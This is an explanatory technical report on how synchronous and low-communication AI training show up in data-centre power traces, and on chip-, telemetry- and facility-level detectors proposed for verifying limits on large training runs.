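# Low-communication and decentralized AI training and its power signature

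## Training steps, power traces and the reason for classifying them

In low-communication training, groups of chips train an AI model mostly on their own and exchange results only occasionally. Ordinary large-scale training keeps thousands of chips on one very fast network, usually in one building, and combines their results about once a second. Low-communication methods need far less network capacity, so a developer can split a single run among distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy writing often confuses: distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant pools of chips, and decentralized training, in which a community of contributors supplies the chips and there is no central coordinator.

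Both arrangements can affect whether outsiders can tell that a training run is under way. A chip draws more power when it computes than when it waits, so a data centre's power draw roughly tracks what its chips are doing. In ordinary training, all the chips compute and wait together, so the power draw rises and falls in a strong rhythm, and researchers have built detectors that look for it.

### What a training step does

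A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. It does so in training steps, and *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open book from the AI platform Hugging Face on training with many chips, divides each step into three parts:

1. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model and compares the predictions with the real text. The result is the loss, a single number that measures the error.
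2. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model's layers and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
3. In the optimizer update, the chip shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In its simplest form the update is

w_new = w_old − η · g

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the shift. Optimizers in practical use, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients, which take up a good deal of memory.

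The backward pass takes more computation than the forward pass. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), who present a collection of power recordings from AI chips in *LLM-PowerTrace*, count one large matrix multiplication in the forward pass of a typical layer and two in the backward pass. A chip often lacks the memory to process its whole share of the batch at once, so it runs both passes on one smaller portion at a time, adds up the gradients and makes one update at the end. This adds a faster ripple to the power draw within each training step.

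A training run repeats the cycle many times. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives recent batch sizes as 4 to 60 million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The first of Meta's Llama models used batches of about 4 million tokens and a training text of 1.4 trillion tokens, so training took about 350,000 steps, each involving much the same work.

Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests, with no backward pass or weight update. A server handles each request in two phases. During prefill it reads all the prompt's tokens at once, which keeps the computing units busy. During decode it generates the reply one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching weights and stored intermediate results from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80–90% of a chip's rated power and decode at 40–60%. Modern servers batch many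 requests together, adding new ones as others finish, so the power follows the number of active requests and has no fixed period.

Inference can also draw power in a repeating pattern, as Wang and colleagues point out. If a server always has the same number of requests in progress, and they start together and produce replies of similar length, they also finish together, so the pattern repeats with each new batch.

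### How many chips train one model

A large training run would take too long on a single chip, so developers usually use data parallelism, in which many chips hold copies of the same model and each copy processes a different part of the batch. One copy of a large model takes up several chips. The weights, gradients and optimizer data of a model with 70 billion weights occupy about 1,120 gigabytes, according to figures in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy fills fourteen of them. In one common way of dividing a copy, the chips exchange intermediate results within every layer, which requires a very fast local network.

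At the end of the backward pass each copy has its own gradient, because it has seen its own data. If every copy went on to update its weights alone, the copies would drift apart. The chips prevent this with an all-reduce, an exchange that averages the gradients and returns the result to each of them:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Suppose two copies of the model compute gradients of 0.4 and 0.2 for the same weight. The all-reduce averages them and gives both copies 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, both copies lower the weight by 0.03 and start the next step with identical values. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that this is the only exchange the chips need in pure data parallelism. The forward pass involves no communication, and the all-reduce happens once per step.

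In synchronous training, all chips exchange gradients and wait for one another at every step. According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, all the machines are put in a single building because these exchanges are so frequent. Engineers try to shorten the wait by overlapping the exchange with computation. The backward pass produces the gradients of the model's last layers first, so the network can begin averaging those while the chips are still computing the rest. According to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, this overlap is no longer complete beyond roughly 512 chips. Every chip in the run then pauses computing at the same time, and the resulting drop in power can be very large. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips whose power might fall from 35 megawatts to 7.

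### Reading a power trace

A power trace is a series of power readings over time. What it can show depends on the meter's sampling rate and averaging window. The sampling rate is the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz). The averaging window is the time over which the meter averages power to produce one reading.

A load might draw 100 kilowatts and dip to 60 for half a second every two seconds. In a minute, a meter that takes ten readings a second would collect 600 readings covering thirty dips. A Fourier transform, the standard tool for finding repetition in a series, breaks this trace into waves of different frequencies, and the spectrum gives the strength of each. The tallest peak is at 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every two seconds. Weaker peaks appear at 1 Hz and 1.5 Hz because a single smooth wave cannot reproduce abrupt dips. A load with the same average power but dips at random times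 would have a spectrum spread over many frequencies, with no such peak.

For synchronous training, the main peak in the power trace's spectrum is at the step frequency, the number of training steps per second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the US utility Dominion found a similar cycle, of about 0.40 Hz, from data centres in its grid records and at first mistook it for a stability problem.

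A slow meter distorts or loses the peak. It must take more than two readings per cycle to register the cycle correctly, so a 0.5 Hz load needs a sampling rate above 1 Hz. With one reading every 1.5 seconds, successive readings fall at different points in the load's cycle, and their pattern repeats only every six seconds. This produces a false peak in the spectrum at about 0.17 Hz, an effect called aliasing.

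The averaging window does a different kind of damage. It multiplies the strength of a wave of frequency f by

| sin(πfτ) / (πfτ) |

where τ is the length of the window in seconds. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use this formula to model a meter. For the 0.5 Hz wave in the example, a window of 0.1 seconds leaves more than 99% of the strength and a window of one second leaves 64%. A window of two seconds leaves nothing, because each reading then covers exactly one full cycle and all the readings come out at 90 kilowatts. A meter that averages over fifteen minutes has no chance of picking up training steps, though it can still register that a load runs at the same level day and night.

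### Where the meter can sit

Electricity reaches a chip through several layers of equipment, and a meter can sit at any of them.

| Level | What one reading covers | Usual instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | One AI chip | Power counter in the chip, or a probe on its supply cable |
| Server | Several AI chips with their processors, memory and fans | The server's own management sensors |
| Rack | About 8 to 12 servers | Metered power distribution unit |
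| Facility | Every hall on the site, with cooling and power conversion | Facility meter on the building's electricity supply |
| Feeder line | All customers on one line out of a local substation | Monitor on the relay that protects the line |

The levels inside the building follow *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026). The server and rack instruments are those in *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a benchmark of inference power consumption. The feeder level comes from Parshall.

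Telemetry is the data a chip reports about itself, such as its power, temperature and memory use. Vercellino and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both collected chip power this way about ten times a second. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also uses readings that software can access. A probe on the supply cable can be far faster. Gargiulo and Kulp used one in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) to take ten million readings a second from a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a meter an inspector could add to an existing rack or facility would take around ten readings a second. Utility billing meters are much slower. By Parshall's count, about 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which record every fifteen minutes or every hour.

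The signal of any one job gets weaker farther from the chip. Power supplies smooth it, cooling and other jobs add their own variation, and feeder readings also include the neighbours' consumption. A typical American feeder peaks at about 6.5 megavolt-amperes, roughly 6 megawatts, while the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. A data centre of that size connects to the grid at a higher voltage, so feeder readings are useful mainly for small sites. Although their signal is weaker, meters farther from the chip depend less on the cooperation of whoever runs the chips.

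### Why anyone wants to classify computing from power

Governments and researchers have proposed rules for large training runs, many of them tied to the amount of computing a run uses, and these rules need a way to check compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot confirm that rivals do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways for an inspector to establish that a group of chips is not part of a large training run. The inspector can show that the chips are incapable of it or classify enough of their working hours as something else. Classifying those hours from the operator's logs or from chip telemetry requires trusting records or hardware that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues argue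 that a power meter clamped around an input cable and secured against tampering avoids the need for this trust. Baker and colleagues include such external sensors among six possible layers of verification, though they consider the technical problems unsolved.

A meter of this kind detects a periodic schedule, not training itself, as Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge. The schedule exists because the chips average their gradients at every step. Since 2023, methods such as DiLoCo have let groups of chips train without most of that exchange. Kryś and colleagues report reductions in synchronisation of up to 500-fold and list harder detection among the consequences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses another safeguard, which is to keep chips in small pods with connections too slow for sharing gradients between pods. This limit would be less effective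 if a training run needed only rare exchanges.

If a developer spreads a training job over several campuses but keeps the chips synchronised at every step, the power draw of each campus still follows the same cycle, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). A developer can also have the chips exchange results less often, whether or not they are far apart. The question is how a power-based check is affected when a developer does both: which parts of the signal weaken, which survive at each kind of meter, and what other evidence of the run remains.

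## Why synchronous training makes power rise and fall

The rise and fall in power starts in the individual chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Vercellino and colleagues measured about 72 watts on idle chips. During a training step, a chip's power draw varies across much of that range.

### One training step on a meter

At the start of a step, all the chips begin the forward pass at nearly the same moment and their power draw jumps. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes chips running close to their rated power in this phase and exceeding it for up to about 50 milliseconds. The draw stays high through the forward and backward passes, apart from a ripple caused by processing the batch in portions.

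Choukse and colleagues attribute the fall in power to the end of the chips' computations rather than the start of the gradient exchange. A chip that finishes early therefore drops to low power and stays there until the slowest chip has finished and the all-reduce is complete. All the chips then start the next step together, and their power rises at the same time. According to *EasyRider*, an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds when it stops to communicate.

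A facility meter records a smoother version of this swing. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* explains that server power supplies hold their input current for one or two mains cycles, so a whole facility needs roughly 50 milliseconds to change its draw. This makes the changes less abrupt, but a cycle lasting a second or more still shows clearly. The drop is also a smaller share of total power at this meter, because ordinary processors, fans and cooling equipment keep drawing power while the AI chips wait.

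### Start-up, checkpoints and failures

Slower events interrupt the cycle. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion weights, the job spent about three minutes loading the model and preparing the data before its regular steps began. At a large site, power demand can climb steeply when training starts, as in a measured trace from a 50-megawatt data centre in the United States that Kim (2026) reproduces in *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support*.

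A training run pauses now and then to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can resume after a fault, and the chips have little to compute during the pause. Many runs also stop at intervals to test the model. Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 16 servers with four H100s each, and the total draw moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts during these tests. Their fine-tuning job ran a test every 48 steps, a schedule that adds a second, slower cycle to the power trace.

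A chip or network link can fail at any time, and when one does, the other chips soon have nothing to do. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a 40-megawatt trace, derived from a training job on H100s, in which a fault cuts power at 193.7 megawatts per second. At that rate the whole load would disappear in about a fifth of a second.

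*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that AI sites cause, describes facility power falling to 20–25% of its full level within seconds and recovering just as quickly. In hourly readings, however, the same kind of load looks like that of a large, fairly steady industrial plant.

### The two-phase load model

Researchers who want to test a detector need many power traces from large training sites, and operators rarely release them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore generated theirs from a model that two electrical engineers built to study disturbances on the grid. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, reduce each training step to a high-power compute phase followed by a low-power communication phase. The length of a step is

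T = 1 / (f₀ (1 + ξ))

where f₀ is the run's basic step frequency and ξ is a small random number, drawn afresh for every step. Three further random quantities set how the step divides into phases, how far the power drops and how much it flickers within each phase. The main settings are as follows.

| Quantity | Value in the model | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Basic step frequency f₀ | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, fixed for each run | Reports linking AI data centres to grid oscillations near 1 Hz |
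| Step-to-step variation ξ | Average 0, standard deviation 0.1 | Published variation in how heavily jobs use their chips |
| Compute phase | 55–80% of the step | Studies that profile chips during training |
| Drop in the communication phase | 30% on average, standard deviation 5 percentage points | Reported reductions during synchronisation |

In a run with f₀ = 1 Hz, a step with ξ = 0.1 lasts 0.91 seconds. If the compute phase takes 70% of that time, the chips spend 0.64 seconds at full power and 0.27 seconds at about 70% of full power. If the next step has ξ = −0.1, it lasts 1.11 seconds.

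Because ξ varies independently from one step to the next, the average pace stays at f₀. The variation only broadens the peak in the spectrum, to a width of about 2πσ²f₀, where σ is the standard deviation of ξ. For the 1 Hz run, this width is 0.06 Hz. Real runs also speed up and slow down for longer stretches. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies of production clusters in which overheated chips, busy processors or congested network links cut the speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1–2%. Their version of the model adds a slow drift in f₀, which moves the peak and makes detection harder for some methods that rely on the rhythm.

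The share of time that the chips spend in each phase matters as much as the depth of the drop. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the strength of each wave in the spectrum of a load that switches between two levels:

A_h = (2S / hπ) · | sin(hπD) |

Here S is the full swing from high to low, D is the compute phase's share of the step, and h is 1 for the wave at the step frequency, 2 for the wave at twice that frequency, and so on. Suppose a 100-megawatt run drops by 30 megawatts in each step, and its compute phase takes up 70% of the step. The wave at the step frequency then has an amplitude of about 15 megawatts, and the wave at twice that frequency about 9 megawatts. A deep dip can produce only a small peak at the step frequency if it is brief. If the low phase took up only 5% of the step,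 the same 30-megawatt drop would produce a wave with an amplitude of 3 megawatts at that frequency.

Ko and Zhu had no measurements from an operator to check their model against. They report that its output resembles published traces, including one from Google, and that researchers at Meta and Amazon's cloud division found it consistent with their own experience. This evidence supports the general shape of the load reasonably well, but the particular numbers much less. Ko and Zhu also assume that a single large run uses 90% of a site's AI power, a figure they call an educated estimate.

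The 30% drop looks modest for a run whose operator does nothing to smooth its power draw. Krajacic and colleagues model a load that falls to 50% of its rated level and cite reports of loads falling to 10%. Kimpson and colleagues also add a constant overhead of 250 watts for every 850 watts of peak computing power, so a 30% drop in computing power becomes a drop of about 23% in total power at the meter. Their simulated signal is probably weaker in this respect than that of many real runs.

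### Why the swings add in full

If every chip follows the same pattern p(t) at the same time, the power of N chips is N · p(t). A chip that drops from 700 to 490 watts swings by 210 watts. Ten thousand such chips swing by 2.1 megawatts, and a hundred thousand by 21 megawatts. The site's average power grows by the same factor, so the drop remains 30% however large the run becomes. If the chips were working on unrelated jobs, the power of some would rise while that of others fell, and much of the variation would cancel out.

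The all-reduce prevents that cancellation. No chip can get a step ahead of the others, so small differences in speed never build up into differences in timing. A diagram in Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* shows each chip's power as a coloured row. Ordinary data-centre work appears as a random patchwork, while training appears as solid bands of colour across the whole cluster. The cluster's total power therefore follows the same pattern as one server's, on a larger scale.

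Vercellino and colleagues measured this growth on a small scale by running the fine-tuning job on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers. The standard deviation of the power rose in a straight line with the number of servers. A proportional increase from 2 servers to 16 would be eightfold, whereas independent fluctuations would have raised the standard deviation only about 2.8 times. They calculated it over the whole job, including start-up and tests, rather than the training steps alone, and tested no more than 64 chips. For the largest clusters, the evidence comes from operators. Choukse and colleagues state that the swing grows in proportion to the number of chips and to the peak power of each, and that it can reach tens of megawatts within a single data centre in extreme cases.

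### What sets the length of a step

Most of a step goes on arithmetic, and one can estimate how long that takes. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass and about twice as many in the backward pass, or six operations in all. The length of a step is then roughly

T ≈ 6 · M · B / (N · R) + t

where M is the number of weights, B the number of tokens in the batch, N the number of chips and R the operations per second that each chip achieves in practice. The last term, t, is the time that the chips spend waiting or exchanging gradients without computing.

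An H100 might sustain 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. With a model of 70 billion weights and a batch of 4 million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 4.1 seconds on 1,024 of these chips and about one second on 4,096. A model of 400 billion weights with a batch of 60 million tokens would take 22 seconds on 16,384 chips. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, M includes only the weights in use, so the steps are shorter than they would be if the model used all its weights.

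The waiting time depends on the network and on the size of the gradients, which grows with the model. Adding chips does little to shorten it. If a developer doubles the number of chips and keeps the same batch, the compute phase takes half as long, but the exchange takes about as long as before. The swing in megawatts doubles, the steps come faster, and the low-power phase takes up a larger share of each step. Faster chips on the same network have a similar effect on the timing.

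Published ranges for the step frequency differ accordingly. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses steps of one to ten seconds, or 0.1–1 Hz. Krajacic and colleagues include frequencies as low as 0.05 Hz, or one cycle every 20 seconds, and Choukse and colleagues describe power drops that recur from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds. Ko and Zhu's model covers only the fast end, 0.5–1.5 Hz. A slow meter registers long steps more easily, but a five-minute recording contains only 15 cycles at 0.05 Hz, compared with 300 at 1 Hz.

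### What meters have recorded

The data-centre industry first noticed these fluctuations in 2023, when the first very large training clusters came into use, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Public measurements of whole sites are still scarce. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* finds that almost all simulation studies of these swings rely on synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from chip telemetry.

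The best public record of such a cycle from outside a site comes from the utility Dominion, which recorded one at 0.40 Hz. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) explains the utility's early mistake about it. In July 2025 Dominion lost a transmission line in an area of Virginia with many data centres. Operators then saw overload alarms and swings of 10–15 megawatts on the one line still supplying the area. Engineers reviewed 24 hours of readings from synchrophasors, fast grid meters that in this case reported 60 times a second, and found that the cycle had been present before the outage. They traced it to a data centre rated at 100 megawatts, whose whole load the outage had shifted onto the remaining line.

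They then looked at about a year of data from the same site. The most common cycle was 0.2 Hz. From mid-June to early September 2024 the main cycle was 0.7 Hz, but it never returned. The 0.40 Hz cycle appeared only after almost a year of operation. Each pattern lasted at least several days. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) later introduced a statistical method for finding such changes and tested it on Dominion's measurements.

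The site's power cycled every 1.4, 2.5 or 5 seconds, and each cycle length lasted for days before another replaced it, as one would expect from a series of training runs with different models and batch sizes. But Mishra and colleagues do not identify the site's workload, and other computing on a fixed schedule could look similar, so it is only an inference that the cycles came from training. Their record does show that a meter out on the grid can detect a data centre's cycle of a few seconds.

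Choukse and colleagues recorded a known workload, a large training job on racks of H100s, and found most of the power variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *EasyRider* analyses what appears to be the same trace and finds that its deepest dips come about 22 seconds apart, producing a prominent peak near 0.045 Hz. The dips may mark the ends of long training steps, with the faster variation coming from work inside each step, or they may come from some other regular pause. From the trace alone, an observer could not be sure which peak was the step frequency. Vercellino and colleagues also complain that the whole-facility profile published by the large cloud companies gives only relative power and covers just a few minutes.

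Vercellino and colleagues used the traces they had measured on up to 16 servers to simulate a year at a 10-megawatt data centre with a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs. The simulation uses one-minute intervals, which are too long to show individual training steps. It does show when people submit jobs, with more activity in the afternoon and evening. When the servers were busy 20% of the time, average power was 39% of the peak. When they were busy 80% of the time, it was 81%, because jobs were queuing and the site ran close to its limit for long periods. The simulated site ran thousands of small jobs a day, so the results are a poor guide to power use at a site that devotes most of its chips to one run.

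### Why grid operators want the swings smoothed

Grid operators also want to reduce these swings. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, but Nvidia says generation takes between one and ninety minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Regular swings can also do harm through resonance, when their frequency matches one at which transmission lines or turbine shafts naturally oscillate. In 2019 the output of a faulty power plant in Florida swung by 200 megawatts at 0.25 Hz, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports that the disturbance reached New England at 50 megawatts and lasted 18 minutes. Some utilities now set limits. Southern Company, which serves the south-eastern United States, allows a facility no more than 10 megawatts of variation in any narrow band of frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models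 Can Be Trusted?*. The 100-megawatt run in the earlier example, whose main wave has an amplitude of 15 megawatts, would probably exceed that limit. Data-center operators are smoothing their load with features in newer chips, with batteries in the racks and with software, which Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes in use on real training jobs. In one simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a chip-level smoothing method raised energy use by 10.5%. Large sites may still have to smooth their load to get a grid connection, which will weaken the peak at the step frequency at the facility meter even if the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

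## How detectors recognise training from power

Smoothing weakens the power rhythm that all the chips in a run share, but training also differs from inference inside each chip. A detector can use that difference if its meter is fast enough and close enough to the chip. A probe on one chip's supply cable picks up changes that last a few milliseconds. A meter on the whole building misses them, so a detector that uses one has to rely on the shared rhythm.

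A detector's detection rate is the share of training recordings it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other recordings it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of all recordings the detector labels correctly, which depends partly on how many recordings of each kind the researchers collected.

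### A probe on one chip's supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Their probe was a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop around the cable that responds to changes in the current's magnetic field. They ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model did inference and three kinds of training:

- full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights;
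- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small fraction of them;
- gradient accumulation, in which the chip works through several portions of data before each update.

Ten five-second recordings of each combination made 680 traces. Another 250 came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip.

The detector uses 30 features calculated from each trace. Most describe the spectrum, such as the share of the signal's strength in each of 14 frequency bands. The rest describe how the signal varies over time, such as how much of the window is quiet and how strongly the pattern repeats. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current, so the detector cannot identify training simply by its higher power draw. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then determines whether the chip is doing AI work and, if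 so, whether it is training or inference.

The forest labelled 97% of the traces correctly when Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on models they had not used to fit it. Labelling every trace "training" would have been correct for 55% of them.

The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. The chip does a lot of arithmetic on the data it fetches during the forward and backward passes, but very little on each weight during the update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit how fast the update runs. The current dips briefly and its spectrum shifts towards lower frequencies. Inference has no such dip because it never updates the weights.

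This feature does not need chips to act together. The H200 ran alone, with no all-reduce. The probe does not respond to fluctuations slower than 34 Hz, so it detects a cycle of one step per second only indirectly, as a rise and fall in the strength of much faster fluctuations.

The feature needs a fast meter. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy was still about 95% when they reduced the recordings to 38,000 readings a second, but that is nearly 4,000 times the rate Kimpson and colleagues expect from a meter at the rack or facility level.

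The 97% figure also comes from favourable conditions. All the traces are from one chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp chose their settings so that every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update. In a run with 20-second steps, most five-second windows would contain no update. Their inference recordings cover forward passes over whole batches, much like prefill. Training includes the same forward pass, which makes the two harder to tell apart, but the recordings leave out decode.

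### Checking a chip against its declared work

A detector that learned from examples of training may fail on a kind of training that was not among them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an alternative that needs no such examples. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspector records the chip doing it, and the detector later flags anything that does not resemble the recordings.

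Kimpson used the same type of probe on an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate one window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits because they have fewer near neighbours. Kimpson set the threshold using a second set of recordings of declared work.

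The forest flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, although it had not been fitted to any such windows. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor for a day, with short episodes of training placed among periods of declared inference. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows crossed the threshold. It detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson could score, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that time was inference, and the chip was idle for the rest. Because the test included so little inference, the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

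The method depends on good recordings of declared work. In one test, Kimpson used recordings of decode alone, and the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that at once. In another test, the forest again learned only decode, but the recordings used to set the threshold included idling. The forest scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training as well. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes, and because it also raised no alarms on declared work, it seemed to be working properly. To catch this fault, Kimpson proposes running known training from time to time and checking that the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

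Recordings from a single day were not enough either. A detector built from a few minutes of decode flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson tested one model of 168 million weights on one chip. An operator that serves many models under changing demand would have to record all of them over several sessions.

An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is running undeclared work, which may not be training. Programs unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Like the optimizer update, the feature is local to the chip, so the method would work the same way if no other chip were involved. The practical obstacle is the number of probes, since a site with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 of them unless one probe can cover several chips, which Kimpson did not test.

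### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Telemetry avoids the cost of probes, because the sensors are already in every chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from one in a laptop to the B200, a data-centre chip two generations newer than the A100. There were 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Software read nine signals once a second:

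- how busy the computing units and the memory were;
- how much memory was in use;
- power and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the computing units and the memory;
- the data flowing into and out of the chip.

One reading per second is too slow to follow a cycle shorter than two seconds, so this classifier cannot depend on distinguishing every training step. It uses 166 features of a 30-second window, including averages, the spread of each signal, how closely power matches its level a few seconds earlier, and how long memory use takes to level off after the start. As in the probe study, a random forest first separates AI work from everything else. The second stage separates training from inference using only patterns over time and ignores absolute levels.

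The study tested whether a simpler measure, arithmetic intensity, could distinguish training from other work. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 ways of running work other than training on an H100, 101 fell inside the training range, including large batches of images and the prefill phase of language models. Because of this overlap, detectors need features that describe change over time.

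With all nine chip models pooled, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training windows and raised false alarms on 3.06% of the others. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference. When the researchers tested the classifier on a chip model left out of its training data, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. But if 10,000 chips are doing inference, a 3% false-alarm rate produces about 300 false flags every 30 seconds, so an inspector could act only on flags that persist or that many chips share.

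The classifier worked on single chips, so its main features do not depend on coordination between chips. In runs on several chips, the traffic between them provided an additional signal, and such runs were harder to disguise. The largest test used eight chips in one server, so runs across several servers remain untested. The results also assume special hardware that would stop an operator from forging the readings.

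*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Kimpson's. Its detector learned only from power traces of training, all from Meta's Llama family of models, and measured how far any other trace lay from those examples. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to them. Inference was farther away, and so was training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary. The experiment used one chip, so the pattern again did not depend on coordination between chips. The ResNet-50 result suggests that the detector learned what training looks like for one type of language model and would need more examples to recognise training in general.

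### Tracking the step frequency at a facility meter

A brief dip in one chip's current disappears in the power draw of a whole site. A facility meter can still register the step frequency, but only if chips act together. When Kimpson and colleagues ran training on a single A100, which had no other chip to wait for, the step cycle changed its draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4%, compared with 30% in Ko and Zhu's load model.

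Kimpson and colleagues built their detector for this facility-level signal and tested it on traces from that model. Each trace with a large training run also includes four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. In the comparison traces, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs remain. Each trace lasts five minutes and has 20 readings a second.

The main difficulty is that the step frequency drifts. A single spectrum of the whole five minutes would spread the drifting peak over many frequencies and flatten it. A spectrum of a few seconds would catch the peak in one place, but chance fluctuations could easily produce a peak of the same height. Kimpson and colleagues therefore take many short spectra and look for a peak that continues from one to the next, a method they borrowed from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

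1. It subtracts the average power and cuts the trace into frames of 16 seconds. Each frame overlaps the previous one by half, so a five-minute trace gives 36 frames, starting eight seconds apart.
2. It computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can distinguish frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which divides the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 narrow bins.
3. It scores every bin against the other bins in the same frame. If S is the strength of the bin and M is the median strength of all 23, the score is

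 L = ln(S / M)

An average bin scores about 0, and a bin with ten times the median strength scores 2.3. Because each frame has its own median, a general rise in the site's power does not look like a peak.
4. It finds the highest-scoring path through the frames, choosing one bin in each. A path's total is the sum of its bins' scores, minus one point for every bin it moves up or down from one frame to the next.
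5. It divides the total by the number of frames and flags the trace if the result is above a threshold.

As a formula, the result is

V = (1/n) · max [ Σ L − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where n is the number of frames, k_j is the number of the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and the maximum is over all possible paths. There are about 10⁴⁹ paths through 36 frames of 23 bins. The tracker uses a standard shortcut, the Viterbi algorithm, to avoid trying them all. For each bin in a frame it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those 23 paths into the next frame.

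Suppose a training run produces a peak of ten times the median strength in every frame. If the peak stays in one bin, V is 2.3. If it moves by one bin between every pair of frames, the path loses 35 points over the trace, but V is still about 1.3. Inference also has a strongest bin in every frame, but that bin jumps around at random, so a path that followed it would lose more points for moving than it gained. The best path through noise still scores above zero, because the tracker can pick out strong bins that lie close together by chance. In one example from Kimpson and colleagues, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, which only 1% of the traces without the large run exceeded.

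At that false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training trace when the step frequency drifted by 0.4 Hz or less (standard deviation), and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A simpler test, which looks for one tall peak at a fixed frequency, detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Because the step frequency drifts in real runs, a detector must be able to follow the peak.

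At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, with 288 windows in a day, an inspector who acted on every flag would investigate an innocent site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that adds up evidence across windows. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The rule assumes that the windows are independent, which would not be true of a real site that ran the same misleading load for weeks.

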